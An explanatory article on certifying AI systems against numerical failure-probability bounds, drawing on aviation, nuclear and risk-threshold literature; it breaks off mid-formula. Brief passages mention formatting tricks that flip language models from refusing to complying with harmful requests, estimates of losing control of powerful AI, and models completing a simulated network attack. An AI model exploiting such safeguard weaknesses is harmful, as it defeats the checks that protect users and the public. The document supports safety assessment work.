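# Certifying AI systems against probabilistic safety bounds

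## What a probabilistic safety certificate is

A probabilistic safety certificate is a signed statement that a named system's failure probability in a stated operating domain is at most a stated number, with a stated confidence. Aviation and nuclear regulators have for decades written some of their safety requirements as numbers, and some researchers now want AI regulators to do the same. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that neither the EU's AI Act nor the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST defines in measurable terms how much risk is acceptable, or how anyone would verify that a system stays under that limit. They propose requiring such a certificate before a system goes into use.

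### A specimen certificate

Here is an imaginary certificate for an imaginary program that sorts incoming chest X-rays into urgent and not urgent. A collapsed lung can kill within hours, so the danger is that the program marks a scan showing one as not urgent.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | X-ray reader, version 4.2, factory settings |
| Failure | The program marks a scan "not urgent" although at least two of three radiologists, working separately, see a collapsed lung on it |
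| Operating domain | Frontal X-rays of standing adults, from two listed machine models, in one country's general hospitals |
| Unit of exposure | One scan read |
| Safety bound (δ) | 1 failure per 1,000 scans |
| Confidence level (1 − α) | 95% |
| Test result | 4 failures in 10,000 scans, a random draw from last year's records; calculated upper limit 0.92 per 1,000 |
| Assumptions | The developer never saw the test scans; next year's patients resemble last year's; the radiologists are right |
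| Expiry | 30 November 2027, or any earlier change to the program or the machines |

The definition of failure covers only one kind of mistake. It excludes missed tumours. It also excludes false alarms, so a program that marked every scan urgent would have a failure rate of zero and pass, despite being useless to the hospital.

The unit of exposure deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because a bound that looks strict per scan can let a program miss many of the cases it should catch. If one scan in 200 shows a collapsed lung, a program can miss about one in five collapsed lungs and still meet a bound of one failure per 1,000 scans. In a hospital where only one scan in 1,000 shows a collapsed lung, a program that never flagged anything would exactly meet the bound. Counting failures per collapsed lung instead of per scan would show that the first program misses about one in five and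 the second misses all of them.

Patients too ill to stand are X-rayed in bed with portable machines, so they fall outside the operating domain. The certificate gives no bound for these patients, though they may most need a fast reading.

Setting the safety bound, δ, is a value judgement, which Levy and Perl assign to a public authority. The authority fixes δ and the operating domain before testing begins. The system passes if the upper limit calculated from the test is at most δ and fails otherwise.

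That upper limit is higher than the observed failure rate of 0.4 per 1,000 because the testers may have been lucky. If the true rate were twice as high, they would expect eight failures but would still see four or fewer about one time in ten. The upper limit is the rate at which a result this good would occur only one time in twenty, which is 0.92 per 1,000. The confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct limit. If the testers repeated the test many times with fresh scans, the calculated limit would be at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. A regulator who tests many products whose true failure rates are slightly above the bound should therefore expect to certify up to one in twenty of them.

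The calculation does not test its assumptions. If the developer had trained the program on some of the test scans, it would still give a limit of 0.92, but that limit would be worthless. For the purpose of expiry, version 4.3 counts as a different program. Levy and Perl require recertification whenever the developer materially updates the system or its operating domain changes.

### Certification, conformity assessment, accreditation

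Certification is the act of confirming in writing that a product meets a requirement. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes all certification as the scrutiny of an argument in which someone claims that a system is safe, offers evidence, and must show why the evidence justifies the claim. Conformity assessment is the process of tests, inspections and paperwork that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements. The maker may carry it out alone, or the law may require an outside certification body.

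An accreditation body assesses the people who tested the X-ray program, not the program itself, and officially recognises them as competent and impartial. With a driving licence, the driving test is the conformity assessment, the licence is the certificate, and approving the examiners is accreditation. A certificate from an unaccredited firm chosen by the developer may be accurate, but the public has no particular reason to believe that it is.

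### How it differs from other kinds of assurance

A developer who has no such certificate will usually have something else to show, and it may be impressive.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a system gets right. Suppose the X-ray program takes a public benchmark of 1,000 scans, five of which show a collapsed lung, and marks all 1,000 "not urgent". It scores 99.5%, but it has missed all five collapsed lungs, and its failure rate is five times the safety bound. Benchmarks also tend to lack an operating domain, because their questions aren't drawn at random from the situations the system will meet. Levy and Perl cite tests in which trivial formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5 to 20% of the time. A benchmark that happens to use the format in which a model refuses would not detect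 this.

A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Within those terms, it is stronger than any statistic. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, although Levy and Perl put the practical limit for such methods at a few thousand neurons. The weak point is the specification. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, thinks that wrong requirements are probably the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, and adds that one can prove anything from an inconsistent specification. Someone might prove that the X-ray program flags every scan showing a gap of more than two centimetres between lung and chest wall. If many dangerous collapses show a smaller gap, the program can still have a high failure rate even though the proof is valid.

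Robustness results for one input are even narrower. The tester takes a single scan, makes thousands of copies with slight random noise, and checks how often the program's verdict changes. RoMA, the method Levy and Perl build on, estimates the probability of a change from how the program's confidence scores vary across the copies. A result of 99.99% means that the verdict is stable under slight noise on this one scan. It doesn't show whether the verdict is correct or how the program will perform on the next patient's scan.

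A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It can cover much that a single number leaves out, such as what staff do when the program stops working, and a probabilistic safety certificate can be part of its evidence. But a safety case can be convincing even when it rests on a false assumption. The case for the X-ray program, for example, might assume that a radiologist rereads every non-urgent scan within the hour, even though the night shift has no radiologist. Rushby cites the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in 2006 and whose safety case an independent review found worthless.

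The certificate a company is most likely to display concerns its management system. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, an auditor checks whether the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. A company can do all of this conscientiously, including recording its program's errors, and still sell a program that misses one collapsed lung in three. Levy and Perl complain, in part, that current regulation accepts oversight logs and appointed officers in place of any commitment about outcomes.

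### Aviation's one in a billion

Proposals of this kind usually cite as a precedent aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Levy and Perl take it as their model and use it as δ in a worked example about automatic emergency braking in cars. The aviation rule is narrower than this use suggests.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades "failure conditions" by severity. A catastrophic failure condition would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Regulation requires every such condition to be "extremely improbable". For manufacturers who use numbers, the FAA interprets this in the circular as an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition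 separately, so the total probability allowed for a whole aircraft is higher.

How much larger depends on a guess from the 1960s. British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of them. They therefore set a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the target by a hundred to get a target for each one.

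Rushby gives another route to the same figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten catastrophic failure conditions each, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition gives roughly one event in the life of the fleet. He also points out that newer types sell in the thousands and fly more. Even with the same yearly use per aircraft, a fleet of 2,000 would have about 20 events. The FAA, however, denies that its values represent accident-rate goals or expectations. It keeps them because aircraft designed under the full set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

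The other rules in that set matter at least as much as the number. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors.

Engineers establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by combining the failure rates of parts, not by flying for a billion hours. Two independent pumps that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation does not work for software, because software does not wear out and two copies of it contain the same mistakes. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical, and points manufacturers to "development assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct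 errors in requirements, design and implementation. The industry guidelines are ARP4754A for aircraft systems and DO-178C for software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance. The FAA describes the guidance in DO-178C as objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. Developers write plans, review requirements, trace each requirement to code and tests, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

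| Severity of failure condition | Probability per flight hour, on the order of | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B, the earlier edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 57 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) | D | 28 |

The top row does not mean that Level A software fails less than once per billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes DO-178C's warning that development to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for testing flight software, prints failure rates and software levels side by side, which can wrongly suggest that each level guarantees the rate beside it.

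Rushby calls this a conundrum. Level B adds eight objectives to Level C, and it is not obvious why eight more should cut the failure rate by a factor of 100. Going from B to A adds a single objective, a stricter criterion for how thoroughly the tests cover the code, and this supposedly buys another factor of 100. The way out that he favours relies on the idea of "possible perfection", where perfect software is software that never suffers a safety failure however long it runs. Checking for errors makes perfection more likely, and the link to failure is then

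P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators set the first factor to 1. They assume that a reactor's protection software has faults, and require enough random testing to show that the second factor is below a threshold, typically 10⁻³. Aviation sets the second factor to 1, so the bound depends entirely on the chance that the software is imperfect. Rushby doubts that this chance is anywhere near 10⁻⁹. He guesses from known incidents that recent flight software fails at a rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. The massive testing of complete aircraft, for which developers claim no credit, plausibly pushes the second factor below 10⁻³. That leaves a chance of about one in 10,000 that software developed under DO-178B is imperfect. The estimate is rough, and he admits to taking shortcuts, but it is five orders of magnitude above the 10⁻⁹ in the table.

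Even so, the safety record is excellent. Levy and Perl, like Rushby before them, observe that nobody has attributed an airliner crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. The code met its requirements. Rushby had already noted that essentially all flight software failures come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. A certificate that defines failure by its outcome would count both crashes as failures.

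Aviation therefore only partly supports the analogy. It shows that a regulator can publish numerical limits, grade them by severity and hold an industry to them, but not that anyone can measure complex software against such a limit, because the aviation industry does not try to. Rushby puts the practical floor for random testing at a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴, and cites a calculation that a test campaign for 10⁻⁹ could take 114,000 years. Levy and Perl propose to replace code inspection with a sampling test, since nobody can trace a safety requirement to particular weights in a neural network. The proposal is reasonable, but its real precedent is the reactor protection system at 10⁻³ rather than aviation.

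Another mismatch is that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, never software by itself, because hazards often arise from interactions between systems. Rushby mentions a take-off during which spurious signals from the thrust reversers made the slats on the front of the wings retract. Certifying an AI model in isolation would miss comparable hazards.

For machine learning in aircraft, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) propose in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* to keep the prescribed development steps and add a failure probability, computed over the operating domain from test data that the developers have never seen. In their illustrative hazard table, an erroneous pitch angle has a limit of 10⁻⁹ per landing approach, while the neural network that detects the runway has a limit of 10⁻⁴. The network does not operate the controls,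 and conventionally certified systems bound and monitor its output. Rushby thinks testing can still establish failure probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. The FAA was more cautious. Its presentation on AI in air traffic management, *New ATM Requirement* (2024), conceded that current practices do not support the probabilistic nature of AI and limited the first version of its certification framework to uses with low safety stakes.

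### Frequency and belief

Even if the X-ray program gives the same answer every time it reads the same scan, it can have a failure probability, because which scans arrive is a matter of chance. Rushby makes this point about software in general: a fault always produces a failure under the right circumstances, and the probability is that of those circumstances occurring. The X-ray program's failure rate is the long-run frequency of failures over a stream of arriving scans, so it can change when the stream changes, even if the code stays the same.

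Engineers use the term aleatory uncertainty for randomness in the world, such as how a coin will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair, and observing many tosses will reduce it. A probability assigned to an epistemic claim measures how strongly a person believes the claim.

The 95% on the specimen certificate is a frequency that describes how the test method would perform over imagined repetitions of the test. It is not the probability that this program meets its bound, although most people will read it that way. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a degree of belief held before the test, which is then updated with the results.

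Two assessors can look at the same test, do the arithmetic correctly, and reach different conclusions about whether a program meets its bound, because they start with different priors. Suppose the first has no initial opinion and treats all failure rates as equally likely. After 4 failures in 10,000 scans, this assessor is 95% sure that the rate is below about 0.92 per 1,000, the same figure as on the certificate. The second has seen rival products fail at around 3 per 1,000, and gives that experience the weight of 12 failures in 4,000 scans. Adding the test results makes 16 failures in 14,000 scans, or 1.14 per 1,000, which is over the bound. She puts the chance that the program meets its bound at about one in three.

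More scans would soon bring the two together with a bound of 1 in 1,000, but not with very small bounds. Ladkin (2005) repeats Littlewood and Strigini's result that to be confident after testing that software fails less than once in a million hours, one must have been about that confident before testing. Belief in a figure like 10⁻⁹ therefore has to come mostly from reviews, proofs and the record of similar systems. Rushby openly treats the probability of perfection as a belief of this kind, which the assessor has to form and be able to defend.

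Even the X-ray certificate, with its undemanding bound, depends on the signatory's belief that next year's patients will resemble last year's and that the developer never saw the test scans. The 95% figure covers only chance in the sampling of scans. A signatory who is only 80% sure of the assumptions should state that on the certificate too.

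## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The test of the X-ray program produced an upper limit of 0.92 missed collapsed lungs per 1,000 scans. Further testing could make that figure more precise but could not show whether it is low enough. The safety bound of 1 per 1,000 allows a hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year to miss 50 collapsed lungs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a missed collapse harms a patient, how much the program benefits everyone else, and how the hospital would read its scans without it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, identify three judgements behind any such bound: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of extra safety should count, and how cautious to be when all the estimates are uncertain. Engineers can supply the estimates, but they have no special authority to make these judgements.

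### The argument for a public number

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set and publish the bound. The case for this has three premises: every deployment accepts some failure rate, an explicit rate is better than a hidden one, and a public authority can set the rate legitimately.

Engineers already accept some risk of failure. Bridges occasionally collapse, and aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is a probability. Many safety engineers would still balk at accepting any failure rate, since in their profession "probably safe" is not safe, according to *The August Problem*, an essay on the EU's AI rules in the newsletter The AI Monitor. But what they reject is a high or unknown failure rate. Refusing a new system also means accepting the failure rate of whatever it would have replaced. The essay gives the hypothetical case of a pedestrian detector that is right 99.7% of the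 time, assisting a driver who is right 95% of the time. This argument works for most products, but not for those that a society refuses at any failure rate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as grounds for prohibition rather than management. The case for accepting some failure rate therefore applies only to systems that someone may lawfully deploy.

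Levy and Perl defend explicit failure rates by comparing them to speed limits. A society that allows a given speed accepts the deaths that come with it, usually without saying so, and they consider a stated failure rate "more honest". The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a speed limit restricts what drivers do, and police can enforce it with radar without estimating a death rate. Enforcing a bound on failures does require an estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies will then have a reason to produce low ones. Their remedies include outside assessors, and separate assessors for each step of a scenario. They also expect a limit fixed in advance to stop companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. That is a real benefit, and hiding the rate wouldn't make anyone's estimates more honest. The risk of biased estimates matters more for some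 systems than for others. Anyone with a fresh sample of scans can recount the X-ray program's failures, but an engineered pandemic has no past failures to count, so a company has a lot of room to be optimistic.

The hardest premise to defend is that an agency has the legitimacy to set the limit. People disagree about the value of a life and about what they owe to future generations, and those who bear a risk are often not those who profit from it, so it isn't obvious why an agency's answer should bind them. Levy and Perl don't specify how the authority should choose δ, and require only that it state δ publicly and be able to defend it to the people affected. The best reply is that companies already make these decisions, without saying so, each time they release a system. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to make them instead. This is a reason to prefer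 a regulator's number to a developer's, but it doesn't show that the regulator's number is right.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first raised the chance that a respondent chose a proposal by 12 percentage points. Government control raised it by only about a quarter as much. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between the two. Respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial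 jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, so a panel of experts might set δ less strictly than the public would want. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask how many failures people would tolerate, so a regulator could cite the survey in support of strictness but could not derive a bound from it.

### Ways of arriving at a number

An obvious standard is the performance of the people whose work the system takes over. If the hospital's radiologists, working alone, miss 0.8 collapsed lungs per 1,000 scans, δ could be set to that rate. Someone still has to decide whether to use the error rate of the average radiologist, the best one, or one who is tired at the end of a night shift.

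European transport regulation has a principle of this kind, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use a looser baseline, comparing a new model with their own previous model or a competitor's. Total risk can then rise gradually without any single release looking bad. If each model may be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6. Comparing every model with the same human baseline avoids this accumulation.

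Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, Koessler and colleagues report, though some looked at the risks people run in everyday activities such as driving, and the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal. This copying may be why Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses the same limit for individuals as the international nuclear and maritime bodies, a one in a million chance of death per year. Regulators agree much less on limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

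| Regulator and hazard | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear regulator, power plants | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant per year | 1 in a million per plant per year |
| UK Health and Safety Commission, transport of dangerous substances | Accident with 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, fixed installations and tunnels | Accident with 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

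For the same number of deaths, the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. Some of the gap may come from how much each limit covers. American rocket launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million, one each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit is more than three times each old one, but it allows about the same total risk. Anyone who adopts a limit from another field therefore has to apply it to the same range of hazards. Comparisons with driving have a further problem because drivers choose to drive, while patients usually have no say in which program sorts their X-rays.

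Cost-benefit analysis sets the acceptable failure rate by weighing a system's benefits against the harm its failures do. If each use brings an average benefit *b*, and each failure does an average harm *h*, the benefits exceed the harms as long as the failure rate is below *b*/*h*. Suppose faster sorting is worth £5 per scan and a missed collapse does £20,000 of harm. The break-even rate is then 1 in 4,000, four times stricter than the specimen certificate. An analyst who puts the harm at £5,000 gets the certificate's 1 in 1,000, so the result still depends on a value judgement about *h*. The formula also doesn't account for how benefits and harms are distributed. The hospital may collect most of the £5 while the patient bears nearly all of the harm.

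Maritime regulators have weighed risks against benefits to decide how much risk is acceptable. They estimated from aviation how much benefit to society offsets one death, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty.

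British law takes another approach, which grew out of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below that limit, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Many regulators add a lower limit, below which this duty ends. If a cheap change would halve the X-ray program's misses, the hospital would have to make it, even though the program already meets its bound. A certificate alone creates no such pressure, because a program that misses 0.9 per 1,000 and one that misses 0.09 both pass. Critics call ALARP vague and say that it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. Still, it combines well with a certificate, since δ can be the upper limit and the duty to improve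 can apply below it.

Public deliberation can inform any of these methods. The US nuclear regulator consulted the public on its safety goals in the 1980s, and Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels of people with different stakes in AI. A panel's answer would depend heavily on how the organisers worded the question. At a hospital that performs 50,000 scans a year, "one miss per 1,000 scans" and "fifty missed collapsed lungs a year" describe the same bound. A panel ought to see both, along with the number of misses expected without the program.

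### Totals, averages and rights

A chatbot that fails once in a million queries will fail 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year, if it handles a billion queries a day. Someone who sends it 20 queries a day will meet a failure about once in 137 years, so individual users have little to worry about. The total may still be a serious concern for a regulator, depending on whether a failure is a wrong cooking time or working instructions for a nerve agent. If use doubles, the number of failures doubles too, although the chatbot still meets its bound. A regulator who wants no more than one failure a day at the present volume has to set δ at one in a billion.

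Older industries set separate limits for individual risk, the chance that a given person dies, and societal risk, the chance that one event kills many. The US nuclear regulator assesses individual risk for people within one mile of a plant and societal risk for the population within 50 miles.

An average can also hide a high failure rate in one group. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 scans in the specimen test came from patients who had previously had lung surgery, and that two of the four failures were among them. Their failure rate would be 20 per 1,000, twenty times the bound, against 0.2 per 1,000 for everyone else, yet the certificate would be the same. If the true rate for this group were 1 per 1,000, a sample of 100 would contain two or more failures by chance less than one time in 200. The authority can prevent this by requiring a separate bound for each group it names, though this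 requires far more testing. It must name the groups in advance, because anyone who keeps searching the results will eventually find a group with a high failure rate by chance. Koessler and colleagues note a precedent for protecting particular groups in American oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

Some harms to rights can be measured as error rates. If a computer system wrongly stops one welfare payment in 10,000, a tester can measure that rate. Discrimination is harder to measure because it may not be visible in any single decision. If a hiring program rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men, someone has to compare the two rates to find the problem, so a certificate would have to bound the difference between them. A surveillance system that correctly identifies everyone at a protest does harm because it is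 accurate, so its error rate of zero doesn't measure that harm.

Even where harms can be counted, a low count does not necessarily make them acceptable. Rights ordinarily protect each person from being harmed for other people's gain, so 9,999 correct payments do not excuse the wrongful one, and the person who lost the money still needs an explanation and a way to appeal. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds draw mainly on the principle of utility, which focuses on general welfare rather than individual liberties. Researchers disagree about how widely to apply such thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite one proposal for thresholds on discrimination and deception, and one scholar who sees serious conceptual obstacles to expressing harms to fundamental rights as risks. Levy and Perl leave fairness out of their certificate. That seems right for a certificate of this kind, because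 a measured error rate is useful evidence of how many people will need a remedy but can't establish whether wronging them was justified.

### What existing rules ask for

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system after its developer has taken safety measures "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The provision sets no numerical limit and does not specify who makes this judgment. Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who find that providers largely certify themselves, so the company that wants to sell a system will often judge whether its risk is acceptable.

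NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations define their own "risk tolerances" but, as Koessler and colleagues complain, gives little guidance on how to do so. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a supplement for developers of large models, advises them to set thresholds for unacceptable risk but allows these to be quantitative, qualitative or both.

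The AI Act sets no acceptable failure rate. It covers both hiring tools and medical devices, and no single rate would make sense for both. That is a reason to set different rates for different products, as aviation does for failures of different severity, rather than to leave them out.

Two American state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to deal with catastrophic risks. Both laws call a risk catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause damage above $1 billion. These figures set how severe an event must be to count, but they don't limit how probable it may be. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that California penalises developers only for failing to follow their own safety frameworks.

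### Limits for catastrophic risk

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence and developers to prove before release that they meet it (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). He has also proposed specific limits. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he reasoned that if one in ten million per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the figure for human extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. At a talk in Munich, he put the meltdown figure at one in a million and extinction at one in 100 million, according to Koch in *Germansplaining*.

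Both versions make extinction at most 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, which is hard to justify. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many, even without counting future generations. Russell's limits are therefore lenient if anything, yet they are far below the risk AI executives expect. Google's Sundar Pichai has put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 10%, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at 25%. Those estimates have no stated period, but spread over a century, 10% is roughly one in 1,000 per year, or 100,000 times the more lenient of Russell's limits.

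The usual limit on risk to individuals would not help in deciding how much extinction risk to accept. If extinction had a one in a million chance each year, each person's annual risk of dying from it would also be one in a million, which Britain's nuclear regulator calls "broadly acceptable". But across eight billion people, that is an average of 8,000 deaths a year.

Max Tegmark of MIT and three students want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they lose control of an all-powerful AI (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, News Sniffer copy). The precedent is a calculation by the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. A Compton constant would be an estimate, not a limit, and nobody can check it by sampling,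 because the event can happen only once.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, and they propose no numerical risk threshold. They recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first chooses a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack. It then maps the steps by which a model could contribute to an attack and works out how capable the model must be before the risk crosses that threshold. This level of capability becomes the capability threshold, and a model that reaches it needs extra safeguards. Testers can measure a model's capability far more easily than the risk itself.

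Companies have adopted capability thresholds, mostly without first stating how much risk they would accept. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable, and the commitments let them define it by capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gave one developer's framework a score of 25% for defining its risk tolerance even in words. The reviewers advised the company to state the most risk it would accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity.

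Anterola and colleagues try to supply the missing step for cyberattacks. They calculate expected harm for each type of attack as

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success,

and subtract the harm that would occur without AI. Their starting point is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they find that safeguards would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies about $67 billion of added harm with public access. They describe most of the inputs as their own illustrative assumptions, and they took the $1 billion from the Californian law, where it refers to a single incident and not a yearly total.

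Perhaps for these reasons, the trigger they propose does not depend on the dollar figures. It uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model needs stronger safeguards once the lower confidence limit on its rate of completing the whole attack is above zero. With the type of interval they use, one success in any number of runs makes the lower limit positive, so a single lucky run can trigger the rule, which they intended to prevent. By spring 2026, two models had met the condition. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They applied the same method to biological weapons and concluded that there is too little evidence to support any number.

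## How much testing a numerical bound needs

When testers draw trials independently and at random from the operating domain, the number of trials needed to support a safety bound depends on the bound, the confidence level and the number of failures that occur, but not on the system's complexity. If those three are the same, a ten-line program needs as many trials as a neural network with a trillion weights.

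### A test without failures

Suppose a system's true failure probability is exactly δ. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − δ, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. A system that violates the bound has a smaller chance still. If the testers pass only systems that complete all n trials without a failure, they can keep the chance of passing a bad one down to α by choosing n so that

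(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − δ). For small δ, −ln(1 − δ) is almost equal to δ, so

n ≈ ln(1/α) / δ.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 99% confidence, it is about 4.6, so the same bound needs about 4,600 trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more trials, while making the bound ten times stricter takes ten times as many at any confidence level.

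| Safety bound (δ) | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence | Same claim by Hoeffding's inequality, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 23,026 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Nuclear engineers have worked with the less demanding bounds in this table. The software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a power station in England, originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands. The testing before licensing was intensive but did not resemble a random sample of real demands, and the experts agreed that all their evidence together supported only a bound of 1 in 1,000. The operator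 then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 was enough. Engineers ran the large statistical test after the licence was granted.

The failure-free test is the shortest that can support a given bound, but it can reject systems that are much safer than the bound requires. A program that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate still has a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A separate bound for the 1% of patients who have had lung surgery would require 3,000 scans from those patients. The testers would have to select these scans deliberately or draw about 300,000 scans at random.

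### When failures occur

The X-ray program on the specimen certificate failed four times in 10,000 scans and still passed. Its upper limit of 0.92 per 1,000 comes from the exact binomial method, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in n trials, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate is p. With no failures, it shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula above.

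Every failure the testers allow makes the test longer. For a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, they need about 3,000 scans with no failures, 4,700 with one, 6,300 with two and 9,200 with four. A fifth failure in the specimen test would have raised the limit to 1.05 per 1,000, and the program would have failed. Even with four, it would have failed if the authority had asked for 99% confidence, because the limit would then have been 1.16 per 1,000.

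The testers have to fix n in advance. Suppose they plan 3,000 scans, see one failure, and continue to 4,700 in the hope of seeing no more. This gives a program just over the bound a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a simpler but much weaker limit. The true rate exceeds the observed rate by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting that equal to α gives an upper limit of

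observed rate + √(ln(1/α) / 2n),

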